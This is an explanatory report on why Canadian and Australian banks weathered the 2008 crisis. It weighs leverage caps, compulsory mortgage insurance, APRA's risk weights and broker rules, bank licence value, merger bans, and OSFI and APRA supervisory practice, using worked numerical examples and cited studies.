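A bank could get around a leverage cap by moving assets to a separate company. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and capital of $5 billion. It sells $20 billion of loans to a company that borrows from investors for a few months at a time, and it promises to lend to the company if those investors stop lending. The bank's reported leverage falls from 20 to 16, so it makes $20 billion of new loans and is back at 20. If the investors then stop lending, the bank has to fund the company as well, which leaves it with assets of $120 billion on the same capital and leverage of 24.

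Canadian authorities had already dealt with a version of this problem. In the 1970s the banks moved many mortgages to subsidiaries, which by 1981 held about as many mortgages as the banks themselves. A change to the Bank Act that year required each bank to include its subsidiaries in its accounts. *Why Didn't Canada Have a Banking Crisis in 2008* (Bordo, Redish and Rockoff, 2011) describes this history and adds that OSFI did not let banks use off-balance-sheet vehicles to evade their capital requirements. When the banks bought the main securities dealers after 1987, OSFI supervised each bank and its dealer as one group. American investment banks stayed separate, under a securities regulator that traditionally focused on whether investors received accurate information. In 2004 that regulator allowed them to increase their leverage.

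The leverage cap counted guarantees, letters of credit and some other off-balance-sheet promises at their full value. It did not count undrawn credit lines, including most of the banks' promises to lend to securitisation vehicles. This left open a route much like the one in the example above, so Bordo and colleagues' description is a little too strong. Canadian banks made only limited use of this route. In 2009 their securitised assets were worth about 10 per cent of the assets on their balance sheets, and including them would not have changed the trend in leverage much.

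American commercial banks also had a leverage limit, and their average leverage fell slightly between 2003 and 2007, but they still lost heavily. Bordeleau and colleagues attribute these losses partly to securitised assets that the American limit left out, so the effectiveness of a leverage limit depends on which assets it counts.

Australia had no leverage cap. When a bank securitised loans, APRA required it to hold capital against any risk it kept. That risk was often a promise to bear the first losses, usually no more than 5 per cent of a pool of ordinary mortgages. A bank that kept no exposure needed no capital against the securitised loans, but it had to tell investors clearly that they could not claim against it. APRA described these rules in its October 2003 submission, *Productivity Commission Inquiry on First Home Ownership*.

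### Compulsory mortgage insurance in Canada

Canadian law required banks to insure any mortgage above 75 per cent of the home's value, a threshold raised to 80 per cent in 2007. The borrower paid the premium. The main insurer was the state-owned Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation, and the government also backed most of the obligations of its private competitors.

Suppose a buyer puts C$10,000 down on a C$200,000 house, then defaults, and the lender recovers C$160,000 of its C$190,000 loan. Mortgage insurance would cover the C$30,000 shortfall. Without it, a lender with a margin of 2 percentage points would need a year's earnings from about eight such loans to make up the loss.

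The insurance protected the banks, but it also removed their main reason to check borrowers carefully. Russell (2012), an economist writing for a Canadian think tank, points out in *No More Swimming Naked* that the state insurer's standards controlled the quality of the loans. Russell treats the insurance mainly as public support for bank profits, but the requirement to insure was also a strict rule. It worked by passing losses to a taxpayer-backed insurer.

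It also meant that the government could loosen lending standards across the country by changing what it would insure. In 2006 it allowed insurance for loans with no down payment and with repayment periods of up to 40 years. Before that, buyers had generally needed a down payment of at least 5 per cent and had repaid over 25 years. A household that borrowed C$200,000 at 6 per cent would still owe about C$193,000 after five years on a 40-year schedule, compared with C$180,000 on a 25-year one. With no down payment, the household on the 40-year schedule would then owe more than the house was worth if its price had fallen by 4 per cent.

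The Canadian government announced in July 2008 that it would tighten mortgage terms, and from 15 October it required a down payment of at least 5 per cent and limited repayment to 35 years. It cut the limit back to 25 years in 2012. By October 2008 Lehman had failed, and the American subprime market had collapsed more than a year earlier. Canada's rules had therefore been moving closer to American ones until shortly before the crisis, and the looser loans had only about two years to accumulate. Canadian house prices then fell only briefly, so the loans never faced a severe test.

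The loosening was the government's decision, not OSFI's, and the insurers would have borne most of the losses. It is therefore evidence against the idea that Canadian policy was consistently cautious, but weak evidence about whether OSFI was cautious.

### Riskier mortgages in Australia

Australian lenders also became less careful in the early 2000s. APRA's 2003 submission reported that some would lend up to 95 per cent of a home's value and a few up to 110 per cent. "Low-doc" loans, for which borrowers stated their income without proving it, were becoming popular. APRA did not ban any of these loans, but it made the low-doc ones more expensive for banks.

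Before October 2004, a home loan qualified for the 50 per cent risk weight if it was for no more than 80 per cent of the home's value, or if an insurer rated A or better covered it. In November 2003 APRA proposed to give the 50 per cent weight only if the lender had checked the borrower's information and ability to repay. Low-doc loans would carry a 100 per cent weight unless they were fully insured or were for no more than 60 per cent of the home's value, according to Network Law News' *APRA Proposes Changes to Home Loan Risk Weighting* (2003). The final criteria took effect on 1 October 2004 (Bright Law, *APRA reviews loans risk weighting*).

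Under the proposed terms, an uninsured low-doc loan of A$300,000 on a A$400,000 home would need A$24,000 of capital instead of A$12,000. If shareholders expect a return of 15 per cent and borrowed money costs 6 per cent, the extra A$12,000 of capital would cost the bank A$1,080 a year. The bank would have to raise the loan's interest rate by about a third of a percentage point to recover that.

That is a modest deterrent, and low-doc loans were still much more common in 2006 than in 2002. The rule made banks hold more capital against the riskiest of the loans they kept, but it had less effect on the rest. Insured loans kept the lower weight, which moved the risk to a handful of private insurers. The three largest held about 80 per cent of the policies, and the RBA warned in September 2004 that a serious housing downturn could put the industry in difficulty. Banks could also avoid the rule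 by securitising loans, and low-doc loans made up about a fifth of the loans behind Australian mortgage-backed securities issued in the first part of 2004. Lenders outside APRA's authority made the loans to people with poor credit histories, and APRA believed that no institution it supervised did so.

APRA also set conditions on loans arranged through mortgage brokers, who usually earn a commission when a loan goes ahead and lose nothing if the borrower later defaults. It had found that some lenders accepted information from brokers without checking it, and its 2002 survey found that lenders rejected a higher share of applications from brokers than of others. A bank could still use brokers, but it had to make sure they applied the bank's credit standards, and it had to monitor and audit the loans they brought in. APRA also considered it good practice for a broker's fee to depend partly on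 the risk of the loans.

These conditions address a problem seen in the United States, where lenders who sold their loans stopped caring whether borrowers could repay. An Australian bank that kept its loans already had a reason to check them, so the conditions probably reinforced a habit more than they created one.

### Whether Canadian banks were less leveraged

Bordo and colleagues charted leverage over time and found that Canadian banks were more leveraged than American commercial banks and securities firms taken together, even though OSFI required more capital than the Basel rules did. If strict capital rules explained why Canadian banks were safe, those banks should have been less leveraged than American ones.

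Some of that gap comes from accounting. American banks could report derivatives after offsetting gains against losses, while Canadian banks had to report the full amounts, which made their assets look larger. The chart also leaves out other lightly regulated American lenders, for which Bordo and colleagues could not find adequate figures. Still, it is hard to argue from these numbers that the average Canadian bank had an unusually thick cushion. Arjani and Paulin likewise found that leverage did not separate the banks that got into trouble from those that did not.

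Bordo and colleagues reply that the most leveraged banks matter, not the average. Part of the American system was extremely leveraged, while no Canadian bank was. One failing firm can frighten lenders away from the others, so a system with one bank at leverage of 10 and another at 35 may be more dangerous than a system with two banks at 22. In their view, the leverage cap protected Canada by preventing extreme leverage at any bank.

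Bordeleau and colleagues' figures on how leverage changed in the four years before the crisis support this. Leverage here is balance-sheet assets divided by shareholders' equity.

| Banks | Limit on leverage | Change in leverage, end of 2003 to September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian major banks | Yes | +1.2 |
| American commercial banks | Yes | −0.3 |
| American investment banks | No | +8.1 |
| British major banks | No | +7.0 |
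| Continental European major banks | No | +5.9 |

Leverage rose sharply only where there was no limit. Before 1980, when Canadian banks had no cap, they ran at leverage of 40 or more. Their average leverage fell to about 25 in 1983, soon after the cap was introduced. The cap was probably not the only cause, because the Latin American debt crisis of 1982 gave banks everywhere a reason to rebuild their capital. Still, this is better evidence than exists for most other explanations, because it shows that the same banks behaved differently after the rule changed.

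Australia is a problem for the argument because its four largest banks had no leverage cap, yet their leverage was still below 20 in 2007. Good profits on ordinary lending, or APRA's other rules, may have had the same effect as a cap. In *Supervisory lessons from the global financial crisis* (2010), Laker said that APRA's most useful contribution was to make banks stronger before the crisis, including through tougher capital requirements. He credited the system's stability during the crisis largely to others, especially the government and the Reserve Bank.

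The reply also covers only some of the failures. It fits the American investment banks and Northern Rock, whose leverage was about 31 at the end of 2006 on Huang and Ratnovski's figures. On the same figures, RBS was at 19, Citigroup at 16 and Washington Mutual at 12, while four of the five Canadian banks were above 20. The Canadian banks could exceed 20 on this measure because OSFI's own measure also counted some long-term debt as capital. A Canadian-style cap on leverage would not have stopped Washington Mutual from making the loans that ruined it. Compulsory insurance would have moved many of its losses to an insurer, but preventing them would have required strict standards for what could be insured, which Canada relaxed in 2006.

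## The view that a protected group of large banks had less reason to gamble

A few large banks have long dominated banking in both countries. Around the time of the crisis, Canada's six largest held 96 per cent of the country's deposits and more than 90 per cent of its banking assets, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Way of the North*. Canada had made it hard to start a new bank, and both governments shielded the largest banks from takeover. Some economists think this protection made the banks cautious. A bank that can count on good profits for decades has little reason to risk them for one very good year, so it may avoid dangerous business even when the rules allow it.

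### How Canada came to have a few large banks

Bordo and colleagues trace Canada's record in 2008 to the nineteenth century. The constitution of 1867 gave the federal government sole power over banking, so a bank with a federal charter, or licence, could open branches across the country. A bank that lent only to wheat farmers in one district could fail after a bad harvest, while a national bank could cover the same losses from its business elsewhere.

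In 1869 the finance minister tried to replace this arrangement with something close to the American system of local banks. The Bank of Montreal, the largest bank, supported the plan, but every other bank opposed it and the minister resigned. His successor kept the branches. *Why the Canadian Financial System Did Well During the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Martin, 2018) attributes Canada's record partly to that decision and to the regular reviews of the Bank Act that began in 1871.

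Parliament then made it more expensive to start a bank. In 1900 a bank needed $500,000 of subscribed capital, and if it failed, its shareholders could lose up to twice what they had put in. In the United States, 60 per cent of the banks that failed in the 1920s had less than $25,000 in capital stock. By 1920 five large banks dominated Canadian banking. Bordo and colleagues compare the industry to a cartel, with the government limiting entry and the Canadian Bankers Association keeping order.

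A small group of banks could also act together when one of them got into trouble. Sovereign Bank had invested in American securities and became insolvent after the crash of 1907. Twelve members of the association guaranteed all its debts and divided its branches among themselves. No panic followed, and the twelve lost nothing once Sovereign's shareholders had paid what they owed. When the Knickerbocker Trust failed in New York a few months earlier, the national banks there refused to help the trust companies, which had been taking their business, and the run eventually spread to the whole banking system. According to a passage from a book by Charles Calomiris and Stephen Haber that Econlib reproduces, the Bank of Montreal let smaller banks fail, so depositors still had a reason to be careful.

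From 1881 to 1900, Canadian depositors lost 0.16 per cent of deposits a year, slightly more than the 0.15 per cent lost across all American banks. From 1901 to 1920 they lost less, at 0.01 per cent a year against 0.05 per cent. Canada's clearer advantage was that one bank's failure did not start runs on the others.

The banks later bought firms in the businesses that caused much of the trouble in the United States. In the 1960s they acquired majority stakes in mortgage lenders. In 1987 the government allowed them to own securities dealers, and within a year four of the five largest banks had each bought one of the four big dealers, which together had about 65 per cent of the market. The fifth started its own. OSFI supervised each group as a whole. Bordo and colleagues call the result a "Grand Bargain", in which the government protected the banks from competition, especially American competition,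 and the banks accepted tough regulation in return.

The bargain made supervision easier, because OSFI had only a few groups to watch and most mortgage lending and securities dealing took place inside them. But the short-term debt market that froze in August 2007 had grown largely outside the banks and OSFI's view.

### Why American risk grew outside the banks

The US Constitution does not mention banking. States chartered their own banks and did not let out-of-state banks open branches, and many banned their own banks from branching too. The federal government began to charter national banks during the Civil War, but these had to follow the same branching rules. Thousands of small banks therefore each depended on the economy of one area, and in parts of the Midwest and South on a single crop.

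Banks this small could not finance the new national industries, so companies raised money by selling securities, and investment banks emerged to arrange the sales. In the 1930s Congress separated investment banks from deposit-taking banks and limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits, at first to 2.5 per cent on savings accounts. By 1980 inflation had passed 10 per cent, so savers moved to money market funds, which bought short-term debt, let customers write cheques and had no bank supervisor. The funds' holdings rose from 1 per cent of American bank deposits in 1978 to 14 per cent in 1988. In Canada, which had no such limit on savings accounts, the share was still only 0.7 per cent in 1988.

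By January 2008 Americans had about $3 trillion in money market funds, nearly six times what they held in private demand deposits. Some of the money went to investment banks through repurchase agreements, in which a bank sells a security and promises to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. In September 2008 one fund could no longer repay its customers in full, and the Treasury guaranteed the funds to stop a run.

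In Canada, too, the main trouble in the 1970s and 1980s had come from lenders other than the big banks, and trust companies failed more often than banks. Canadian deregulation let the banks absorb such firms. When Congress repealed the American separation of commercial and investment banking in 1999, many people expected commercial banks to buy the investment banks too, but the investment banks were already important and mostly grew on their own.

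American banks could also change supervisors by switching between state and national charters, so a supervisor with strict rules risked losing banks to a more lenient one. Dividing oversight among several supervisors made risks harder to see, because statistics on banks come mostly from the reports banks file with their supervisors, and a divided system was unlikely to produce a full picture.

Olmem, reviewing Calomiris and Haber's *Fragile by Design*, objects to this history because American banks could open branches nationwide by the mid-2000s, much as Canadian banks could, and the crisis came anyway. Bordo and colleagues would answer that the securities firms and competing regulators were too well established by then. As early as 1893 a Canadian bank president told an American audience that it might be "too late to adopt our practices". Their answer is plausible but hard to test, since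 a theory in which early choices have lasting effects can explain why almost any later reform failed.

### What a bank's owners have to lose

The history explains why Canada had few banks, but not why those banks should have been careful. Economists base that argument on franchise value or charter value, the present value of the profits, beyond the cost of capital, that a bank expects to earn if it stays in business. This report calls it licence value, because the owners lose those profits if the bank fails and the authorities close it.

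Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and capital of $5 billion. Its owners can make a bet with a 90 per cent chance of earning an extra $1 billion and a 10 per cent chance of losing $20 billion. The expected gain is $0.9 billion and the expected loss is $2 billion, so the bet loses money on average. But the owners can lose only their $5 billion of capital, and the deposit insurer or other creditors bear the remaining $15 billion. The owners' expected loss is therefore only $0.5 billion, so they profit on average.

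Now suppose the bank has a protected market and earns $1 billion a year above its cost of capital. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those future profits are worth $10 billion, which the owners would also lose if the bank failed. Their expected loss rises to $1.5 billion, so the bet is no longer worth making. If competition cuts the extra profit to $0.2 billion a year, the value of future profits falls to $2 billion and the expected loss to $0.7 billion, and the bet is worth making again.

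*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, by Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, models this choice formally. It describes licence value as "intangible capital" that can take the place of ordinary capital. It also shows that stricter capital rules partly offset their own effect by lowering licence value. If the bank in the example has to hold another $4 billion of capital, and capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than deposits, its profits fall by $0.2 billion a year and its licence value by $2 billion, so its owners have only $2 billion more to lose, not $4 billion.

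Their preferred remedy combines capital rules with a limit on deposit interest rates, which stops banks from competing away their profits. The protection may not last, since the old American limits preserved banks' profits only until savers found somewhere else to put their money.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether greater competition had reduced the value of American bank licences and so led banks to take more risk and hold less capital. Data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 supported the idea, and Hellmann and colleagues rely on this result. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, extended the work to more than 100 holding companies between 1986 and 1994. They estimated licence value from the gap between a company's market value and the book value of its assets. If the market values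 a bank's assets at $520 million and replacing them would cost $500 million, the licence is worth $20 million, or 4 per cent of assets. Banks with higher licence value had steadier share prices, held more capital and spread their lending more widely, but were about as likely as other banks to make risky loans.

Evidence from many countries gives this view less support. In theory, competition could make banks more or less stable. It can shrink licence value, but a bank with few competitors can charge borrowers more, which makes them more likely to default. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship between competition and stability in either direction. *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2020) recoded those studies, added 35 others and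 reached the same conclusion. The average effect across countries is therefore probably small. It could be larger where a government protects a few banks as firmly as Canada did, but that can't be assumed.

Licence value in Australia seems to have been high. For every $100 of assets in 2007, the owners of the big banks had roughly $5 of capital and, with shares at about three times book value, another $10 or so of value that depended on the bank staying in business. The $10 is probably too high, because share prices before the crisis also reflected hopes of fast growth, but the owners still had a good deal to lose.

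A valuable licence discourages a bank only from taking risks it recognises. The bank in the example knows the odds of its bet, but a bank that buys a top-rated CDO because it trusts the rating does not think it is gambling. CIBC, one of Canada's protected banks, lost billions on structured credit. Licence value can explain why Canadian and Australian banks did not knowingly take big risks, but it is less useful for explaining why most of them did not take such risks by mistake.

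### The four pillars policy and the refused mergers

A cautious bank may be worth more to a bidder than to its current shareholders. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion, capital of $5 billion and after-tax profits of $0.7 billion, and investors value it at ten times its profits, or $7 billion. A bidder who expanded its assets to $150 billion on the same capital would earn $1.05 billion. If investors ignored the extra risk, the bank would then be worth $10.5 billion, so the bidder could offer $8.5 billion and still gain $2 billion. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would have to expand the bank themselves.

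Australia's large banks faced little of this pressure. In 1990 the government said it would not allow mergers among the four largest banks (ANZ, Commonwealth, National Australia and Westpac) and the two largest insurers. The Wallis review, which led to the creation of APRA, recommended dropping the policy, but in 1997 the government lifted the ban only for the insurers, leaving the four pillars policy. An investor also needed official approval to own more than 15 per cent of a bank.

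Canada protected its banks through ownership rules. Until 2001 no investor could own more than 10 per cent of a large bank, and after that the limit was 20 per cent of its voting shares. The government also kept the banks from buying one another. In January 1998 Royal Bank of Canada and Bank of Montreal announced a merger, and in April Toronto Dominion and CIBC did the same. They argued they needed to be larger to compete with foreign banks. In December the finance minister, Paul Martin, refused both mergers. He said they would concentrate too much economic power, reduce competition and leave the government with fewer options if a large bank got into trouble. It would be much harder to find a healthy bank to buy a failing one if there were four big banks instead of six.

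Bakir (2019), in *How do mega-bank merger policy and regulations contribute to financial stability?*, argues that merger policy and regulation helped keep the Canadian and Australian banking systems stable. They protected the largest banks from hostile takeover, domestic or foreign, and limited how big they could grow. Smaller banks expanded less overseas and had fewer connections to the foreign banks that got into trouble.

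The argument fits what Bell and Hindmoor found about American and British bankers, who felt strong pressure to match their rivals' profits. But Bakir's work is an exploratory case study of Australia with Canada as a comparison. Both countries protected their large banks and both avoided a crisis, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without protection. Protection did not make Australian banks grow slowly, though it may have let them grow through ordinary loans. The four pillars policy did not stop them from buying smaller banks, and in 2008 Westpac bought St George and Commonwealth bought Bankwest.

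Politicians set both policies, largely because they worried about competition and public opinion. Neither policy was based on a supervisor's judgement about what it could understand. If the refusals made Canadian banks safer, OSFI deserves little of the credit.

### Why governments kept the bargain

Calomiris and Haber think political institutions explain why some governments make such bargains and keep them. In *Everything is Political* (2014), an excerpt from their book, they describe bank regulation as a contest between coalitions of politicians, bankers and borrowers over who may open a bank, who can get credit and who pays when banks fail. They count 14 American banking crises in 180 years. Over the same period Canada had two, in 1837 and 1839, both short and mild.

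In Canada, only the national parliament could change banking law. A group of small local banks would have had to win a majority across the country, and the big banks' branches already served most places. In the United States, small banks could defend themselves state by state, with support from farmers who distrusted Wall Street.

Calomiris and Haber also compared 117 countries. Olmem reports that 34 of them had avoided a banking crisis since 1970, but only 6 of those had also provided plentiful credit. At a Hoover Institution seminar, Haber put the number with significant credit and no crisis at 13, so the total depends on how much credit counts as enough. All 13 were island city states or democracies whose constitutions restrained populism. But deciding which constitutions restrain populism takes judgement, and it is easier to see the restraint in a country already known to be stable.

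Their account of 2008 is more disputed. They argue that the politics of approving American bank mergers led to looser mortgage standards, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then spread through the whole market. The Democrats on the official inquiry blamed deregulation and lobbying for letting lightly regulated finance grow, while the Republicans put more weight on low interest rates and government housing policy.

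### What protection cost

Banks' protected profits may come at their customers' expense. The Minneapolis Fed reported that some Canadians complain their banks withhold credit and charge too much. Bordo and colleagues acknowledge that a concentrated system may charge monopoly prices, be slow to adopt new ideas and invest too little in new industries, but they do not try to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of stability.

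In earlier work, they found that between 1880 and 1980 the gap between what banks charged borrowers and paid depositors was no wider in Canada than in the United States, and that returns on equity were similar. They suspected that Americans were paying for the effort of keeping an unstable system stable. They did not study the years after 1980, when Canadian banks absorbed many of their competitors. In 2006, large Canadian banks earned less on their assets than large American ones, although the two groups had different mixes of business, so their profits show no obvious sign of overcharging.

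If Canadian banks did not earn unusually high profits, protection cannot have made their licences unusually valuable, as the theory requires. The licences could still have been valuable, without customers paying more, if national branches lowered the banks' costs and made their profits steadier. Demsetz and colleagues count efficiency as a source of licence value. But in that case the branches would have done more to discourage gambling than the limits on competition did.

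Slower innovation is harder to measure. The Cato Institute's *Moving Beyond Ideology* describes the economist Gary Gorton's view that American banks had little reason to innovate in the calm decades after the 1930s because regulation protected their profits. Protecting banks from competition holds back both good and bad innovations. The same lack of interest in new products would have been useful in 2006, when many of those products were CDOs.

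### Banks too big to fail

American defenders of large banks soon cited Canada as proof that a few giant banks could be safe. The economists Boone and Johnson set out this argument to dispute it. Britain also had a few large banks and had to rescue two of the largest.

A valuable licence does less to discourage gambling when a bank is so large that the government may be unable to let it fail. In the earlier example, the protected owners had an expected loss of $1.5 billion and turned down the bet. If they expect a rescue that leaves them with half of their capital and licence value, the expected loss falls to $0.75 billion and the bet is profitable again. Lenders who expect a rescue also have less reason to monitor the bank.

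Canadian officials and bankers have tended to deal with this danger by acting before a bank fails. In the C.D. Howe Institute's *Crisis-Prone US Banking System Can Learn from Canada*, Dan Ciuriak, a former finance ministry official, argues that bankers had good reason to cooperate, because one failure could reduce the value of every bank's charter. Acting early also makes Canada's record harder to interpret, since the lack of failures may partly reflect an unwillingness to let banks fail. Kryzanowski and Roberts, cited by Bordo and colleagues, argue that Canadian banks survived the 1930s because regulators were lenient with them, and that the banks were not necessarily solvent. In 2024 the C.D. Howe Institute warned against taking nearly 30 years without a significant failure as proof that Canada had contained the risk of bank runs.

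## The view that supervisors intervened early and often

Many people who credit OSFI and APRA with the outcome of 2008 believe the two agencies knew their banks well, asked awkward questions during the boom and insisted on answers. Banks can look for business that written rules do not cover, but a supervisor can also examine one bank's plans and tell it to change them. In *It's Hip to Be Square*, an IMF blog post, Viñals (2010) noted that countries with the same rules fared very differently in the crisis, and gave "better supervision" as one reason.

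APRA has published its methods in some detail. It is harder to find evidence that the methods changed what banks did.

### Failures that changed the supervisors

Canadian Commercial Bank and Northland Bank collapsed in September 1985, the first Canadian bank failures since 1923. Together they held less than 1 per cent of the banking system's assets, and they had lent heavily to oil, gas and property businesses in the western provinces. Arjani and Paulin write that the surprise led to a national inquiry. Federal agencies had not shared information well during the failures, so the law that created OSFI in 1987 also set up a committee to make them share it. OSFI's superintendent chairs the committee, whose first members included the governor of the Bank of Canada and the heads of the finance ministry and the deposit insurer. It met often during the 2008 crisis.

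The large Canadian banks had learned hard lessons too. House prices fell by 18 per cent in Vancouver in 1982, and a slump in commercial property in the early 1990s forced the banks to set aside much more for bad loans.

In Australia, the failure came later and reflected worse on the supervisor. HIH, one of the country's largest general insurers, collapsed in March 2001, less than three years after APRA took over its supervision. In October 2002, APRA introduced a new system for rating firms and deciding how to respond. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the collapse. Laker, APRA's chairman, said in 2010 that the qualities the IMF was by then recommending to all supervisors echoed what the commission had urged on APRA.

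So both agencies had reasons to become stricter well before 2008. Arjani and Paulin also cite a study by Cecchetti, King and Yetman, which found that economies with a banking crisis between 1990 and 2007 fared better in the turmoil that followed. But past failures do not guarantee better supervision. More than a thousand American banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, and American supervisors still missed the risks that built up in the following decade.

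### Principles instead of detailed rules

OSFI practises what it calls principles-based supervision. A detailed rule might forbid a bank to lend more than 95 per cent of a home's value, but a bank could obey it and still arrange a second loan, from another lender, to cover the buyer's deposit. A principle that the bank must satisfy itself that the borrower can repay would cover both loans. OSFI can issue such principles as guidance without waiting for Parliament to pass a law, and it has legal powers against banks that ignore them. Arjani and Paulin argue that this approach adapts more easily to new business and gives banks fewer gaps to exploit.

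The drawback of a principle is that its effect depends on what the supervisor is prepared to enforce. American supervisors also put many of their expectations into guidance, including those on governance and risk management. *Good Supervision*, an IMF working paper (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023), reports that some American banks seem to have doubted whether the guidance was enforceable. Britain's regulator also relied on principles before 2008, but with a light touch. OSFI's willingness to enforce its guidance may have set Canada apart.

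The leverage cap, with its separate limit for each bank and its penalty for breaches, is the best-documented example of that willingness.

### How APRA rated a bank

APRA's system has two parts. The Probability and Impact Rating System (PAIRS) estimates how likely a firm is to fail and how much damage its failure would do. The Supervisory Oversight and Response System (SOARS) uses those estimates to set the level of supervision. APRA revised PAIRS in early 2008, and its *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018) describes the revised version.

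Supervisors score a firm from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) on its board, its management, its risk governance and six kinds of risk, such as credit risk and liquidity risk. Each kind of risk gets one score for inherent risk, the danger in the business itself, and another for how well the firm controls it. The average of the two is the net risk. If a bank's lending scores 2.0 for inherent risk and 1.0 for controls, its net credit risk is 1.5.

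The supervisors then weight each category by its importance to the firm. If credit risk scores 1.5 and has a weight of 40 per cent, and everything else averages 1.2, the bank's total net risk is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.2, or 1.32. They score its capital in the same way, usually giving half the weight to the amount and quality of that capital, a quarter to the bank's earnings and a quarter to its ability to raise more capital. Scores of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0 would give 1.35. Both totals are about 1.3, so the bank's overall risk of failure also scores about 1.3.

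APRA raises the overall score to the fourth power to get a probability index, so a score of 1.33 becomes about 3 and a score of 2 becomes 16. A bank whose score worsens from 1.33 to 2 therefore counts as about five times as likely to fail. APRA chose this curve because it roughly matches the long-run default rates of firms with different credit ratings.

A second index measures impact, mainly from the size of the firm's liabilities. The square root of the product of the two indices shows how much attention the firm should get. A healthy big bank with an impact index of 250 and a probability index of 3 scores about 27. A small credit union in serious trouble, with an impact index of 2.25 and a probability index of 81, scores about 14, so it gets about half as much attention.

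Before 2008, PAIRS had the same main components, but APRA did not assess a firm's controls separately for each kind of risk. APRA replaced both systems with a single model between October 2020 and June 2021, as it told the firms it supervised.

APRA describes the scores as "ultimately subjective" and uses peer reviews and comparisons between similar firms to keep them consistent. It tells supervisors not to lower a strategy's risk score because of good short-term results, and to judge whether a board has the skills that the complexity of its business demands. Both instructions would have helped in a boom. A firm with basic products will usually get a low score for market risk. PAIRS therefore allows complexity but holds complex banks to a higher standard.

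It would not necessarily have exposed the risk in a CDO, though. Supervisors may use credit ratings to gauge credit risk, and the top layers of CDOs had excellent ratings. A supervisor who trusted the ratings as much as the bank did would have given the CDO a low risk score.

### How a rating led to action

APRA uses the combination of probability and impact to place a firm in one of four categories, which it calls stances. The table follows APRA's *Supervisory Oversight and Response System* (2010).

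| Stance | APRA's view of the firm | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Should not fail in any reasonably foreseeable circumstances | Regular reviews and analysis of the firm's data |
| Oversight | Should not fail, but could be vulnerable in extreme conditions | More frequent reviews, investigations by outside experts, requests for a new business plan |
| Mandated Improvement | Unlikely to fail soon, partly because APRA expects to step in | A repair plan with deadlines, higher capital requirements, formal directions, a ban on acquisitions |
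| Restructure | Will probably not keep its promises unless APRA acts forcefully | New capital, managers or owners; limits on business; loss of licence |

A firm that chooses an aggressive business plan can stay in Oversight permanently. APRA watches it closely and makes clear that it has little room to take on more risk. A firm with weak controls has to agree on a plan to fix them, and APRA expects it to return to Normal.

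A firm cannot stay in Mandated Improvement. It must recover, leave the industry or move to Restructure, where APRA's enforcement staff take over. APRA considers Mandated Improvement the stage when it can most affect whether a firm survives, because the firm's managers are still in charge and there is still time to change course.

This system's main advantage is that it makes inaction harder. A supervisor who gives a bank a bad score has to prepare a matching plan of action. A supervisor who wants to avoid a confrontation can still give the bank a better score, so the system relies on the internal checks. APRA does not aim to prevent every failure, because it thinks trying to do so would burden firms and stifle the financial system.

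### Boards, peers and home loans

In *The global financial crisis and beyond*, a speech from late 2009, APRA chairman Laker reported that over the previous year the agency's staff of about 600 had held more than 570 formal consultations with firms, reviewed risk ratings more than 1,200 times and analysed almost 3,200 financial returns. These figures cover insurers and pension funds as well as banks, and they come from a year when APRA was working at its highest intensity, so they are weak evidence of how closely it watched banks in 2005.

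APRA's supervisors met the boards of the firms they supervised as well as the managers, and compared each firm with its peers. Laker told his 2010 audience that "nothing focuses the mind of a board more" than hearing from APRA that it lags its peers in managing some risk. Comparisons with rivals' profits had pushed American and British bankers towards risk, while APRA gave Australian directors reason to worry about lagging their rivals in managing it.

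Comparing firms with their peers can reveal outliers, but not whether the whole industry has become careless. To check for that, APRA reviewed one kind of business across all firms at once. For some years before the crisis, these reviews focused mainly on home lending, and APRA also stress-tested the banks' home loans.

A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in conditions much worse than the present. Suppose a bank has A$100 billion of home loans. If 1 per cent of borrowers default and the bank loses 20 per cent of each defaulted loan, it loses A$0.2 billion. If unemployment rises and house prices fall, so that 6 per cent default and the bank loses 35 per cent of each defaulted loan, it loses A$2.1 billion. That would wipe out A$2 billion of capital, but a bank with A$5 billion would survive. The test can also show which loans would cause the largest losses.

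Laker credited this work and the tougher capital requirements for higher-risk loans with keeping losses on home loans low. This is the best-supported claim made for APRA because the requirements came years before the crisis, though they probably had only a modest effect on low-doc lending.

Some of the methods Laker praised came too late to explain the outcome. In late 2010, the team that compared risks across each industry was only about two years old, and banks did not yet have to produce a formal statement of how much risk their boards would accept.

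### The IMF's "Learning to Say No"

The IMF published the fullest general case for this kind of supervision in May 2010. Elliott, Narain and colleagues (2010), in *The Making of Good Supervision*, subtitled "Learning to Say No", argue that most countries had broadly the same rules but supervised their banks differently. They list six marks of good supervision:

- Intrusive supervisors know a bank from the inside and do not rely only on what it reports.
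- Sceptical supervisors question what the industry is doing, even when profits are good.
- Proactive supervisors act before a problem causes losses.
- Comprehensive supervisors watch the whole of a banking group and the activities at the edge of their authority.
- Adaptive supervisors keep up with new products and markets.
- Conclusive supervisors make sure that a bank fixes the problems they find.

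These qualities require both the ability and the will to act. Ability comes from legal powers, enough money and staff, a clear strategy, and good relations with other agencies. Will depends on a clear mandate, skilled staff, independence from politicians and the industry, and accountability to the public. The IMF paper treats the will to act as harder to develop.

Legal power is not much use to a supervisor who is unwilling to face opposition. Suppose a product earns a bank A$100 million a year, and a supervisor thinks it might one day cost the bank A$2 billion. Stopping it would bring immediate complaints from the bank, its shareholders and perhaps a minister, and if the supervisor is right, nobody sees the loss that was avoided. If the supervisor does nothing, the product may stay profitable for years.

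OSFI and APRA had some of the features on the IMF's list, including a clear mandate. Laker thought APRA's single purpose had kept it free of distractions.

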